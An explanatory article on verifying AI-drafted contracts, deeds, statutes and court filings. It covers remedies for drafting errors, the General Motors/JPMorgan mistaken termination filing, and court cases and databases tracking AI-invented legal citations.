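# Verifying AI-drafted contracts, deeds, laws and court filings

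## How legal text binds, and how a draft can go wrong

Lawyers, companies, legislatures and members of the public now use artificial intelligence to draft contracts, property deeds, bills, regulations and court filings. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece after training on a very large body of writing. Verification means finding out whether a draft is correct before it takes effect. It matters more here than for most writing because many legal documents change people's rights as soon as someone signs, files, registers or enacts them, even if they contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Drafting errors are much older than AI, and most of the law on them comes from mistakes that people made. A court interpreting a lease does not generally ask whether a person or an AI wrote it.

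Operative text, such as a contract clause, a section of a statute or a court order, itself creates, changes or ends legal rights. Supporting text argues or informs. The cases a lawyer cites in a brief are supporting text, so if one is wrong, the judge or the opposing lawyer can still notice before anyone's rights change. An error in operative text takes effect without that check. One document often contains both kinds of text. A judgment, for example, contains pages of reasons followed by an order, and only the order requires someone to pay.

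### How each kind of document takes effect

A contract usually takes effect when the parties sign it, and from then on the written words govern. Clarke and Kapnoullas, in *When is a Signed Document Contractual*, quote the classic English statement of the rule from *L'Estrange v Graucob*, which says that without fraud or misrepresentation the signature binds, and it is "wholly immaterial" whether the signer read the document. The High Court of Australia's decision in *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004) shows how far this rule goes. A manager at a medical wholesaler signed a haulier's credit application so that the haulier would store and deliver flu vaccine. A printed request to read the conditions overleaf appeared just above the signature line, but he did not read them. The conditions freed the haulier from liability for damage to the goods. When the vaccine spoiled at the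 wrong temperature, the distributor that had bought it sued and won $683,061.86, but the High Court made it pay the money back.

Courts then read the signed words as a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would understand them, and disregard what either side privately intended. The UK Supreme Court did this in *Arnold v Britton and others* (2015), a case about 91 holiday chalets whose 99-year leases had a service charge that began at £90. In most of the leases the charge rose by a tenth every three years, but in 25 it rose by a tenth every year. Both versions of the clause are good English, and they differ by a couple of words. For a lease from 1980, the yearly version comes to over £2,500 in 2015 and over £550,000 in 2072, while the three-yearly version would reach only about £1,600 by 2072. The tenants lost by four judges to one. The majority found nothing seriously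 wrong with the wording, and held that a court interpreting a contract should not relieve people of imprudent terms. Lord Carnwath dissented because he thought only the clearest words could justify such an improbable bargain.

A deed must meet several formalities, which are the forms, wording or acts that the law requires before a document has effect. Under section 1 of the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989*, which covers England and Wales, the document must make clear on its face that it is a deed. An individual must sign it before a witness, who attests the signature, and must deliver it, which means showing an intention to be bound. For a company, either two authorised signatories can sign, or one director can sign before a witness. Many dealings in land also require registration at HM Land Registry.

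A registry can register a deed that nobody validly made. In the Court of Appeal's *South Bank Hotel Management Company Ltd v Galliard Hotels Ltd* (2026), the documents were a 999-year lease of a hotel annex in London and an underlease that required the hotel's management company to pay rent for the annex. Both were dated 16 June 2008, and the Land Registry registered them three weeks later. Each appeared to carry the signature of the sole director of all three companies involved, but he had signed neither, a defect that proofreading could not have found. The trial judge relied on a provision that protects good-faith purchasers, treated the documents as valid and ordered the management company to pay £1.4 million in rent arrears. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the director knew that he had not signed, and his knowledge counted as the companies' own. Almost eighteen years after registration,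 it sent the case back to the judge to decide whether the leases might still take effect in equity, a body of rules that can soften strict legal form, and whether to correct the register.

A statute takes effect by enactment. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same text before the President signs it, but the courts do not verify that they did. The standard example is the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. The Senate passed a bill under which Medicare would pay for certain equipment, such as wheelchairs, for 13 months. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that later sued, a Senate clerk changed the 13 to 36 before sending the bill to the House of Representatives. The House passed the version with 36, and the President signed a version with 13. The Congressional Research Service (2007), which does research for Congress, suggested that the likely cause was a provision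 in the same section that gave 36 months for oxygen equipment. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of Public Citizen's suit under the enrolled bill rule, by which courts treat the final copy signed by the presiding officers of both houses as conclusive. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutionality of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* records that district courts dismissed several parallel suits for the same reason.

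A filing on a public register takes effect once the registry accepts it. Registry staff typically check that the form is complete, not that the filer meant to file it, and one mistaken form released the security for a $1.5 billion loan. A paper filed in a lawsuit depends instead on certification. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. This certification is one form of sign-off, a named person's approval that a document is correct, but the brief changes nobody's rights until a judge acts on it.

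### What can undo an error

The easiest remedy for a mistake in a contract is interpretation, in which the court reads the wrong word as the right one and leaves the document unchanged. According to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009), a report of a House of Lords decision, a court can do this only if both the mistake and the correction are clear on the face of the document. Maitland Chambers' *Littman & Anor v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd* (2005) describes a lease that met this test. One clause said "landlord" where only "tenant" made commercial sense, so the judges read it as "tenant". Blake Morgan's *High Court construes registered security document to correct an obvious mistake* concerns a large batch of deeds, all in the same form, that gave the wrong date for the agreement they referred to. The deeds were already on the public register at Companies House, so before correcting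 the date the court had to consider outsiders who might read them there.

If a document makes sense but does not record what the parties agreed, interpretation will not help. The party needs rectification, in which a court corrects the document to match the true agreement. 33 Bedford Row's *Rectification (Collatory Case)* sets out the usual English requirements. The parties must have had a common intention on the point, shown it outwardly and still held it when they executed the document, and the document must fail to reflect it by mistake. The High Court's *FSHC Group Holdings Limited v Barclays Bank plc* (2018) shows how much effort this can take. After an acquisition, someone noticed that part of the promised security was missing from the paperwork. FSHC provided it in 2016 by joining two existing security agreements, which carried heavy extra obligations and which nobody on the deal had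 reviewed. FSHC obtained rectification, but only after five days of hearings in 2018 and an appeal that ended in 2019. CMS's *Court of Appeal lays down new test for rectification of contracts* explains that a party with no earlier binding contract to rely on must prove what both sides actually intended and that they had communicated it to each other. The appeal judges thought it right that this should be difficult, because the written words should nearly always prevail.

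American courts call the same remedy reformation. The fullest account of its use is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund* (2013). ASB advised pension funds, which put up at least 99% of the money for a series of student-housing ventures, and Scion ran the properties. Scion's main reward was a "promote", an extra share of the profits once the investors had earned a set return. The two sides settled its terms by email in May 2007. A junior lawyer who had worked on such deals for only a few months then drafted the third agreement. She put the first promote payment one paragraph too early, before the investors' capital was repaid, and copied the agreement electronically for two later ventures. Nobody on ASB's side noticed the error, but the trial judge found that one of Scion's founders did and said nothing.

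The mistake surfaced in 2010, when Scion used a right to sell its stake in one of the copied ventures. The partners had invested about $47 million in the venture, which was by then worth $35.5 million, but the written formula gave Scion $1.83 million, including a promote of about $1.5 million. Without the promote, it would have received $347,792.46. To win reformation of all three agreements, ASB had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the parties had reached a specific earlier understanding and that Scion knew of the mistake and kept silent, which it was able to do with the emails. ASB's president had not read the later agreements carefully, if at all, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that failing to read an agreement carefully does not bar reformation unless it amounts to a failure of good faith and fair dealing. The trial judge also awarded ASB more than $3.2 million in legal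 fees, but the Supreme Court reversed that award because ASB's law firm had worked for free to avoid a malpractice claim.

The law of mistake can also release a party from the contract altogether, but that remedy seldom suits a drafting error. In Delaware, a party that failed to read the contract cannot use it. English courts treat a contract as void for a shared mistake only if the mistake makes performance impossible or essentially different from what the parties contemplated, under the test in the Court of Appeal's *Great Peace Shipping Limited v Tsavliris (International) Limited*. A party that wants to keep its deal but move one paragraph also has little use for a remedy that cancels it.

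Statutes are harder to repair, because a court that rewrites one is doing the legislature's job. The scrivener's-error doctrine lets judges correct an evident clerical slip, but they use it sparingly. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the US Supreme Court declined to repair a visible slip. Congress had amended the Bankruptcy Code's section on professional fees and deleted "or to the debtor's attorney". That left a sentence without an "or" it needed, and a section that listed three kinds of professional in one place and four in the next. The Court conceded that the result was ungrammatical, but it found the meaning plain and the effect short of absurd, and denied a lawyer his fees. It said Congress could amend the statute if it had meant something else. The Court indicated that a missing "not" might be a different matter. An association of bankruptcy lawyers had pointed out the deletion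 before the House voted, in two sentences among 472 pages of written statements, but had not objected to it.

The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000). A schedule of "consequential" amendments to an arbitration statute, read literally, abolished a right of appeal that nobody had proposed to abolish. Lord Nicholls added words to preserve the right, but said a court may do this only if it is "abundantly sure" of three things: the provision's purpose, that the drafter and Parliament inadvertently failed to achieve it, and the substance of what Parliament would have enacted had someone noticed the error. Otherwise, only amendment or repeal can correct the provision, and either requires a new vote and usually applies only to the future.

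A court order with an error in it still binds until the court that made it or a higher court changes it, and the time limit for an appeal is short, often only weeks. Small slips are easier to correct. In England, the "slip rule", rule 40.12(1) of the Civil Procedure Rules, lets a court correct an accidental slip or omission in its own judgment. The High Court's judgment in *Zhiming Huang & Ors v Credit Suisse (UK) Limited* (2025) includes a note of such an amendment.

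### Six kinds of drafting error

Whether a reader can see an error in the document greatly affects how hard the error is to undo. It also determines what materials a checker needs.

| Kind of error | Example | Does the text alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation: a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist | A brief cites a judgment that no court ever gave | No. Someone must look for the source |
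| Unsupported citation: a reference to a real source that does not say what the text claims | A brief cites a real case about leases for a rule about wills | No. Someone must read the source |
| Missing required words | A would-be deed has nothing on its face to mark it as one | Yes, to a reader who knows the formality |
| Internal inconsistency | One clause gives 30 days' notice, another 60 for the same event | Yes, though not which of the two is wrong |
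| Wrong number or name | 36 months in place of 13 | Only when the result is absurd or clashes with another passage |
| Well-formed clause that does not match what was agreed | A profit share comes before the return of capital | No. Someone must compare it with a record of the agreement |

The boundaries are not always sharp. "Landlord" for "tenant" is a wrong name that a reader can spot from the text, while 36 months of wheelchair rental looks reasonable. A mismatch can also leave a small trace. In the Scion agreement the word "and", which should introduce the last item in the list of payments, appeared one paragraph too early because the two paragraphs before the last were in the wrong order. A very attentive reader might have asked why, but would still have needed the May 2007 email, which was not in the agreement, to know which order was right.

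### Why fluent wording is weak evidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next in the training text receives a higher probability. Later rounds reward answers that people or automatic graders rate well. This makes the model very good at producing wording that fits, but the calculation itself doesn't check a sentence against the parties' deal or the statute book. Supplying those documents or connecting the model to a search tool leaves much less to guesswork, though the model still writes by choosing a likely next token.

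Legal writing makes plausible guesses easy. A case citation has a rigid pattern of party names, volume, page and year, and a model can fill in that pattern perfectly while citing a case that doesn't exist. This is a hallucination, content that an AI model produces with no basis in fact or in its sources. A model can get numbers wrong in a similar way. After "for a period of", both "13 months" and "36 months" are natural continuations, and "36 months" becomes more likely if it also appears a few lines away. The Senate clerk made a similar mistake, if the Congressional Research Service guessed right.

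Clumsy sentences and typing errors in a human draft give the reader some warning that the author was tired or lacked the necessary expertise. A model's prose tends to be just as smooth when the content is wrong, so the reader has to check the content item by item.

Suppose a hypothetical long agreement contains 400 items that could be wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, cross-references and defined terms. If each item independently has probability p of being correct, the whole draft is error-free with probability p⁴⁰⁰. At p = 0.995, only about 13% of drafts are error-free, and the average draft contains two errors. At p = 0.9999, about 96% are error-free, so a firm that produced a hundred such agreements should still expect around four to contain a mistake. For 99% of drafts to be error-free, the drafter could make only about one error in 40,000 items. Review improves these odds according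 to its catch rate, the share of a draft's errors that it finds.

The weak assumption here is that errors are independent. Real errors cluster, since one misunderstanding can spoil several clauses. For a given average number of errors per draft, clustering means that more drafts have no errors and the rest have more errors each. Errors also cluster across documents when drafters reuse a template. ASB's lawyer misplaced her paragraph once, and the error ended up in three agreements.

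## A mistaken filing that released security for a $1.5 billion loan

In October 2008 a law firm acting for General Motors filed a form that ended the main security for a $1.5 billion loan to the carmaker. Neither side wanted this. Paralegals and lawyers prepared the form without AI, and the lenders' bank and its own law firm had a draft for two weeks before the filing. The case therefore shows what skilled people could miss when signing off documents before AI drafting.

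### Financing statements and termination statements

A secured lender has a claim on particular property of the borrower, called collateral, and can be repaid from that property ahead of other creditors. In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations, governs most security over equipment and other goods. To protect its claim against other creditors, which lawyers call "perfecting" the security, a lender normally files a financing statement, form UCC-1, with a state office. The form names the borrower and the lender and describes the collateral, and the office gives it a file number. If the borrower goes bankrupt while the security is unperfected, the lender can still claim its money, but only alongside the unsecured creditors, who often recover little.

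A termination statement cancels a financing statement. The filer ticks a box on a UCC-3 form and gives the file number of the earlier filing. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Decision on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, from March 2013, explains that since 2001 the lender has not had to sign this form. Anyone may file it if the lender has authorised the filing. Without that authorisation the form has no effect, even if the public register shows a termination.

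### How the wrong number got in

JPMorgan Chase Bank was the administrative agent, the bank that runs a loan for a group of lenders, on two unrelated General Motors financings. One was a 2001 "synthetic lease", in which a separate entity buys property and leases it to the company that uses it. It provided up to about $300 million, secured by twelve pieces of real estate. The other was the $1.5 billion term loan, which a different group of lenders made in 2006 and which was secured by equipment and fixtures at 42 GM facilities. JPMorgan had 28 financing statements filed for the term loan. The most important by far was filed in Delaware under file number 6416808 4.

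The synthetic lease was due to end on 31 October 2008, with about $150 million still owing. GM asked its law firm, Mayer Brown, to prepare the papers for repaying the lease and releasing the lenders' security, according to the federal appeals court in New York (*In re Motors Liquidation Company*, Second Circuit, 2015). A partner gave the job to an associate, who asked a paralegal to search for filings against GM in Delaware so that he could list the financing statements to terminate. The paralegal was not familiar with the transaction and did not know what the search was for. He came back with three file numbers, but one of them, 6416808 4, did not belong to the lease.

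The associate put all three on the closing checklist, the list of documents needed to complete the repayment. A second paralegal then drafted a termination statement for each. On the third form, he typed Mayer Brown's internal matter number for the synthetic lease because he believed he was working on a lease filing.

On 15 October the associate emailed the drafts to JPMorgan's law firm, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. The drafts ran to nearly a hundred pages and included ten termination statements, but the associate did not attach the financing statements that these would cancel. Two days later a Simpson Thacher lawyer replied "Nice job on the documents" and asked only that the words "for the Investors" be removed after the bank's title. Mayer Brown then sent an escrow agreement, which gave instructions to the title company that would hold the papers until GM paid. It listed 47 documents or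 groups of documents and gave the three file numbers. The same lawyer said "it was fine" and signed it. GM repaid the lease on 30 October, and Mayer Brown sent the termination statements for filing that day.

### What each reader could have noticed

The first paralegal could not have known that one of the numbers was wrong, because nobody had told him which loan mattered. The associate was better placed to catch the error, because he had the main lease agreement, which identified the lease's properties, and could have looked up each financing statement to see what it covered. Nothing in the opinions suggests that anyone at Mayer Brown did so.

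Simpson Thacher had not acted for JPMorgan on the term loan, so its lawyer had no reason to recognise the number. The closing checklist contained two clues. It described the third filing as covering "equipment, fixtures and related collateral located at certain U.S. manufacturing facilities", whereas the lease financed real estate. It also listed the filing date as 30 November 2006, five years after the lease began. Both clues would have been harder to notice in a long list than they are in hindsight. One of the lease properties was an engine plant in Flint, Michigan, so a reference to manufacturing was not absurd. Even the two correct filings dated from April 2002, about six months after the lease began.

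A managing director at JPMorgan probably had the best chance of catching the mistake. He was supervising the repayment, he received the checklist and the draft termination statements, and he had signed the term loan agreement for the bank. That agreement was dated 29 November 2006, one day before the filing date on the checklist. But the papers never mentioned the term loan, and few people would connect an eight-digit filing number with an agreement signed two years earlier.

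One document in the batch, the agreement ending the lease, had the correct scope. It allowed GM to terminate only financing statements "relating to the Properties", which the 2001 papers defined as the lease's real estate. The checklist conflicted with this agreement, but only someone who compared the two and checked the definition could have noticed.

### Intention or authorisation

GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. About two weeks later, another law firm acting for JPMorgan discovered the termination statement, which had been on the register for more than seven months. A new financing statement could no longer help, because a lender's secured status is fixed at the date of the bankruptcy filing. GM still repaid the outstanding $1,481,656,507.70 on 30 June, but the court's order allowed the money to be reclaimed if the security proved to have lapsed. The committee representing GM's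 unsecured creditors sued JPMorgan a month later.

Both sides accepted that the filing was a mistake. They disagreed about whether a lender must intend to end the particular security named in a termination statement, or need only authorise someone to file the statement. JPMorgan argued that it had authorised GM to release only the lease security, so Mayer Brown had gone beyond its authority. The evidence on intention all supported JPMorgan, as every witness from either side had believed that the papers concerned only the lease.

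The Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Motors Liquidation Company set out its case in its *Plaintiff-Appellant's Opening Brief* (2014). The statute requires the lender to authorise "the filing", which the committee read as the act of filing and not its legal consequences. It argued that the 2001 reform had dropped signatures to make electronic filing easier, and had left in place earlier decisions that held lenders to mistaken terminations. It also argued that a test of intention would excuse every lender that made a mistake, since nobody intends to make one, and would require anyone searching the register to find out what the lender had been thinking.

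The bankruptcy judge sided with JPMorgan. He applied the law of agency, under which a person acting for another has authority only if he reasonably believes that the other wants the act done. GM did not believe that JPMorgan wanted to release the security for the term loan, and the judge held that matching file numbers did not make up for the lack of that belief. The Commercial Finance Association (2014) filed a brief supporting his decision when the dispute reached Delaware, whose version of the UCC governed the filing.

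The Second Circuit had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to settle the point of state law. Chief Justice Strine (2014) answered for the court in *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Motors Liquidation Company v. JPMorgan Chase*, relying on three linked provisions. Section 9-513 makes a termination statement effective when filed. Section 9-510 limits that effect to filings by a person entitled to make them, and section 9-509 allows a person to file if the lender "authorizes the filing". None of them mentions intention, and the court refused to add it as a requirement. The court also defended the rule as policy, because other lenders rely on the register and have no practical way to discover what a bank understood when it approved a form. Strine added that lenders would have little incentive to check their filings if courts excused mistakes.

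That reasoning explains why the error was much harder to undo than the misplaced paragraph in the Scion agreement, which a court could rewrite for the parties who made it. A lender that ends its security by mistake can put a notice on the register that the record is unreliable, but this does not revive the old filing, so the lender must file again to get its security back.

The remaining question for the Second Circuit was whether JPMorgan had authorised this form. In January 2015 the court held that it had, because JPMorgan's side had received the draft, raised no objection and signed escrow instructions that identified the filing by number. The bank's goal was a separate matter from whether it had allowed Mayer Brown to file the form.

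The review therefore did more harm than failing to catch the error, because the approval it produced made the filing effective. If Mayer Brown had filed the same form without showing it to the bank or its lawyers, JPMorgan would have had a much stronger argument that it had not authorised the filing. Approving a document may supply the consent that gives it legal force, though the people who approve it often think they are only checking it for errors.

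### What the error cost

The lenders kept some of their security for the $1.5 billion loan. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's 2019 *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting AAT's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* records that 26 local filings survived. These covered fixtures, which are goods attached to land or buildings closely enough to count as part of them. The parties then spent years arguing about which machines in GM's plants were fixtures.

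A 2017 trial considered whether 40 sample assets from three plants were fixtures. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2018) describes a trial with 31 witnesses and over a thousand exhibits, which led to a 196-page opinion. Up to $1 billion was at stake, according to a report carried at the time by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). ABI's *JPMorgan Scores Partial Win in $1.5 Billion GM Bankruptcy Dispute* reported that the judge found most of the assets were fixtures, including robots and conveyor belts. One of the surviving filings gave the wrong location for a plant in Michigan, but the lenders could still rely on it because the creditors had challenged it too late.

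The case settled in 2019 for $231 million. The court papers did not disclose how JPMorgan, a law firm and the hundreds of investors in the loan had divided the payment, according to *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles* (Hals, 2019). The order approving the settlement shows that Simpson Thacher was a party to it (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2019). The payment entitled the lenders to about $68.5 million back as unsecured creditors, according to the Motors Liquidation Company GUC Trust's *Form 8-K* (2019). The net cost was therefore about $162.5 million, or 11% of the sum that GM had repaid, before ten years of legal fees. Any contributions from others reduced the lenders' share of that cost.

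### Reading the form and checking the number

A proofreader would have passed the termination statement, because it had a genuine file number in the correct box, the right date for that number and the bank's correct name. Comparing the closing papers with one another would not have caught the error either, and might have falsely reassured the reviewer. Mayer Brown had drafted the termination statements from the checklist, so the same wrong number appeared in the checklist, the form and the escrow agreement.

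The error shows up only when someone looks up each number on the register and asks which loan the filing secured. For the three Delaware filings on the checklist, the result would have been this:

| File number | Filing date | Description on the checklist | Loan it secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2092532 5 | 12 April 2002 | Real property and related collateral in Marion County, Indiana | Synthetic lease |
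| 2092526 7 | 12 April 2002 | Real property and related collateral in Marion County, Indiana | Synthetic lease |
| 6416808 4 | 30 November 2006 | Equipment and fixtures at certain US manufacturing facilities | Term loan |

The reviewers had the information in the first three columns. To fill in the fourth, which makes the mistake obvious, they would have needed the original financing statements and the loan papers. They would also have had to compare the collateral, because GM was the borrower and JPMorgan the agent on both loans, so all three filings could have passed a check of the names alone. The third filing covered equipment and fixtures at 42 facilities, while the lease had begun with twelve properties.

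More reviewers would have added little if they had worked from the same papers. If four people check a draft independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting an error, all four will miss it only one time in sixteen. But the people who reviewed the GM papers were not independent, because they all started from the associate's list and assumed it was right. An AI proofreader given the same hundred pages would have had the two clues in the checklist, but not the records needed to determine whether the list was right.

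Mayer Brown could also have built the list from the lease's closing papers by noting the financing statements filed for the lease. A general search against a company as large as GM will find filings for other loans, which someone then has to remove from the list. Starting from the closing papers avoids that problem and also shows whether the search missed a filing that needs to be terminated.

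## Invented citations in court filings

Unlike General Motors' termination statement, a brief doesn't change anyone's rights when a lawyer files it. But invented citations in briefs take up a lot of court time, and by October 2026 a public database listed more than two thousand court decisions about AI-invented material.

The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers cited judgments that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after the airline's lawyers reported that the cases did not exist. The judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Rule 11 generally requires a legal argument to be supported by existing law, and other judges still quote the ruling's remark that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

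### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, usually fake citations, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It held 116 cases in May 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by that December. Charlotin listed 1,522 at the end of May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American.

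Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, but these figures include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

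Charlotin also classifies the errors. Among the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case, 28 involved a misrepresentation of the law or a real case, and 14 involved a false quotation. Many filings had more than one kind of error. Six of the 50 contained false quotations or misrepresented cases but nothing listed as fabricated, so checking only that each case existed would not have caught them. The most common outcome was a warning, in 12 entries. Only five decisions ordered anyone to pay money.

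None of these figures is an error rate. The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = N × e × c

Here N is the number of AI-assisted filings, e is the share of them with at least one bad citation, and c is the share of those bad filings that someone notices, a court writes about and the database picks up. Nobody knows any of the three, and the 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 fit very different values of e equally well. If lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings and one bad filing in ten reached the database, then about 0.4% of the filings were bad. If they made 100,000 and one bad filing in fifty reached it, then 18% were bad.

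The growth of the database is ambiguous for the same reason. Lawyers may be using AI more or checking it less, or judges and opponents may have learned to look for invented citations. Self-represented litigants appear more often than lawyers, but that does not show that they make more mistakes per filing. Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a separate British tracker that includes suspected and disputed cases. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64 of the first 100 entries to litigants representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors at a higher rate.

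### Leiske v. Kidd: removing the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd* is a Delaware dispute over advancement, meaning who must pay a party's legal fees while a case is still going on. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected brief.

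The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but left the statements in place. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) gave the example of a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, which the corrected brief still cited for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

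The correction removed the quotation marks from the brief's false quotations, leaving paraphrases that the cited cases did not support. This made the errors harder to find. Anyone can search a judgment for a quotation and see that the words are missing, but a checker has to read the case to learn that a paraphrase is wrong.

When the defendants pointed this out, the lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Later, Will rejected the complaint because the parties have nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations to a tribunal. By then she had decided the fee dispute in the plaintiffs' favour. In July she ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why she should not sanction them. Among other things, she wanted to know who had entered the prompts, whether any lawyer had verified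 the cited text, and whether the paralegal's edits had made it into the final brief.

The sanctions ruling came on 13 November. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool he used, Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm, which Brinsa reports had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the ruling, says the firm's rules required an experienced lawyer to check AI output.

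Other lawyers have tried the same kind of correction. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case with the $110,204.38 total, a filing left out the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. According to Vaquill, the federal court called this a coverup.

### An invented case in a decision to prosecute

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, charged a boy with an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a Senior Crown Prosecutor decided to continue. Her internal written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) sets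 out this sequence from the High Court's judgment.

The boy, by then 14, asked the High Court to overturn the decision. The CPS did not disclose the record to his lawyers until 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing. The lawyers soon found that the cited case was not in the law reports. In a witness statement dated 15 October, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that her legal propositions were not in that case either, and tried to add this to their challenge.

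On 29 October the two judges described her explanation as "unsatisfactory", but held that it made no difference to the outcome. They considered the added ground unarguable and left the prosecution in place. Their judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that it understood the false case came from an AI summary in an internet search, and the CPS told the newspaper that the error arose from online legal research.

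The prosecutor's record was supporting text, since it gave reasons for a decision that others could challenge. But it had greater consequences than a bad citation in a brief usually has. For more than five months, it helped to justify the use of state power against a child, and no opponent saw it. The child's lawyers might never have read it if they had not gone to court.

Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an earlier CPS error in an extradition appeal. CPS staff cited two non-existent authorities in their grounds of opposition, and junior counsel repeated both in the next document. Nobody identified them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. Junior counsel later raised questions internally, shortly before the other side did. The written argument filed in February 2026 omitted both authorities without explaining why.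 Senior managers then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same CPS lawyer.

The CPS had cited the two authorities to show that courts still followed *Pilecki*, a 2008 House of Lords decision. In National Archives' *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, the judge relied on real cases to confirm that they did. An invented citation can therefore accompany a correct statement of law, which makes an experienced reader less likely to check it.

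In all three disputes, the side that had used false citations still won the point at issue. The errors wasted the courts' and opponents' time, but there is no sign that they changed anyone's rights. The consequences are worse when a judge adopts an invented case in an order.

### What a signature certifies

Delaware's Court of Chancery has its own version of Rule 11, and Will explained two of its consequences in *Leiske*. Lawyers cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry, so relying on a paralegal or a program does not satisfy it. A firm also shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

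The rule also applies to people who sign as a formality. Lawyers from another state often need a local lawyer to sign alongside them, and Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) describes a local lawyer who did this without checking the citations. The judge held that the lawyer had "vouched" for his Texas colleagues by signing, and fined him $1,000.

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied general professional duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. Under the opinion, which is advisory, managing lawyers should set clear policies on permitted uses of AI, and the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion does not quantify that amount, as Vaquill points out, so each firm must decide how much checking is enough.

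Florida's more specific 2026 rule requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer could argue that the *Perconti* citation passed that test, since the case exists and may have been cited accurately. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring a man representing himself to swear both that his citations were accurate and that they supported the propositions he cited them for.

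In England the duty comes mainly from lawyers' professional obligations to the court. In the leading decision, *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court considered two incidents together, including a tenant's claim that cited five fake cases. The court told lawyers to verify references against authoritative sources, according to New Law Journal. The judges referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. According to DT Next, they also warned that a lawyer who submits false material could be in contempt of court. The most serious conduct could even be the crime of perverting the course of justice, for which a judge can impose life imprisonment.

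Carelessness does not normally amount to contempt of court. *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (Grimshaw, 2026) concerned a solicitor who had not checked a paralegal's research. According to Solicitor News, the judge declined to start contempt proceedings because there was too little evidence that anyone had knowingly put false material before the court. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, is now considering reforms. Lord Justice Birss, a senior judge, has suggested that lawyers might have to certify that a document contains no AI content or that they have verified it.

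### Whether existing duties are enough

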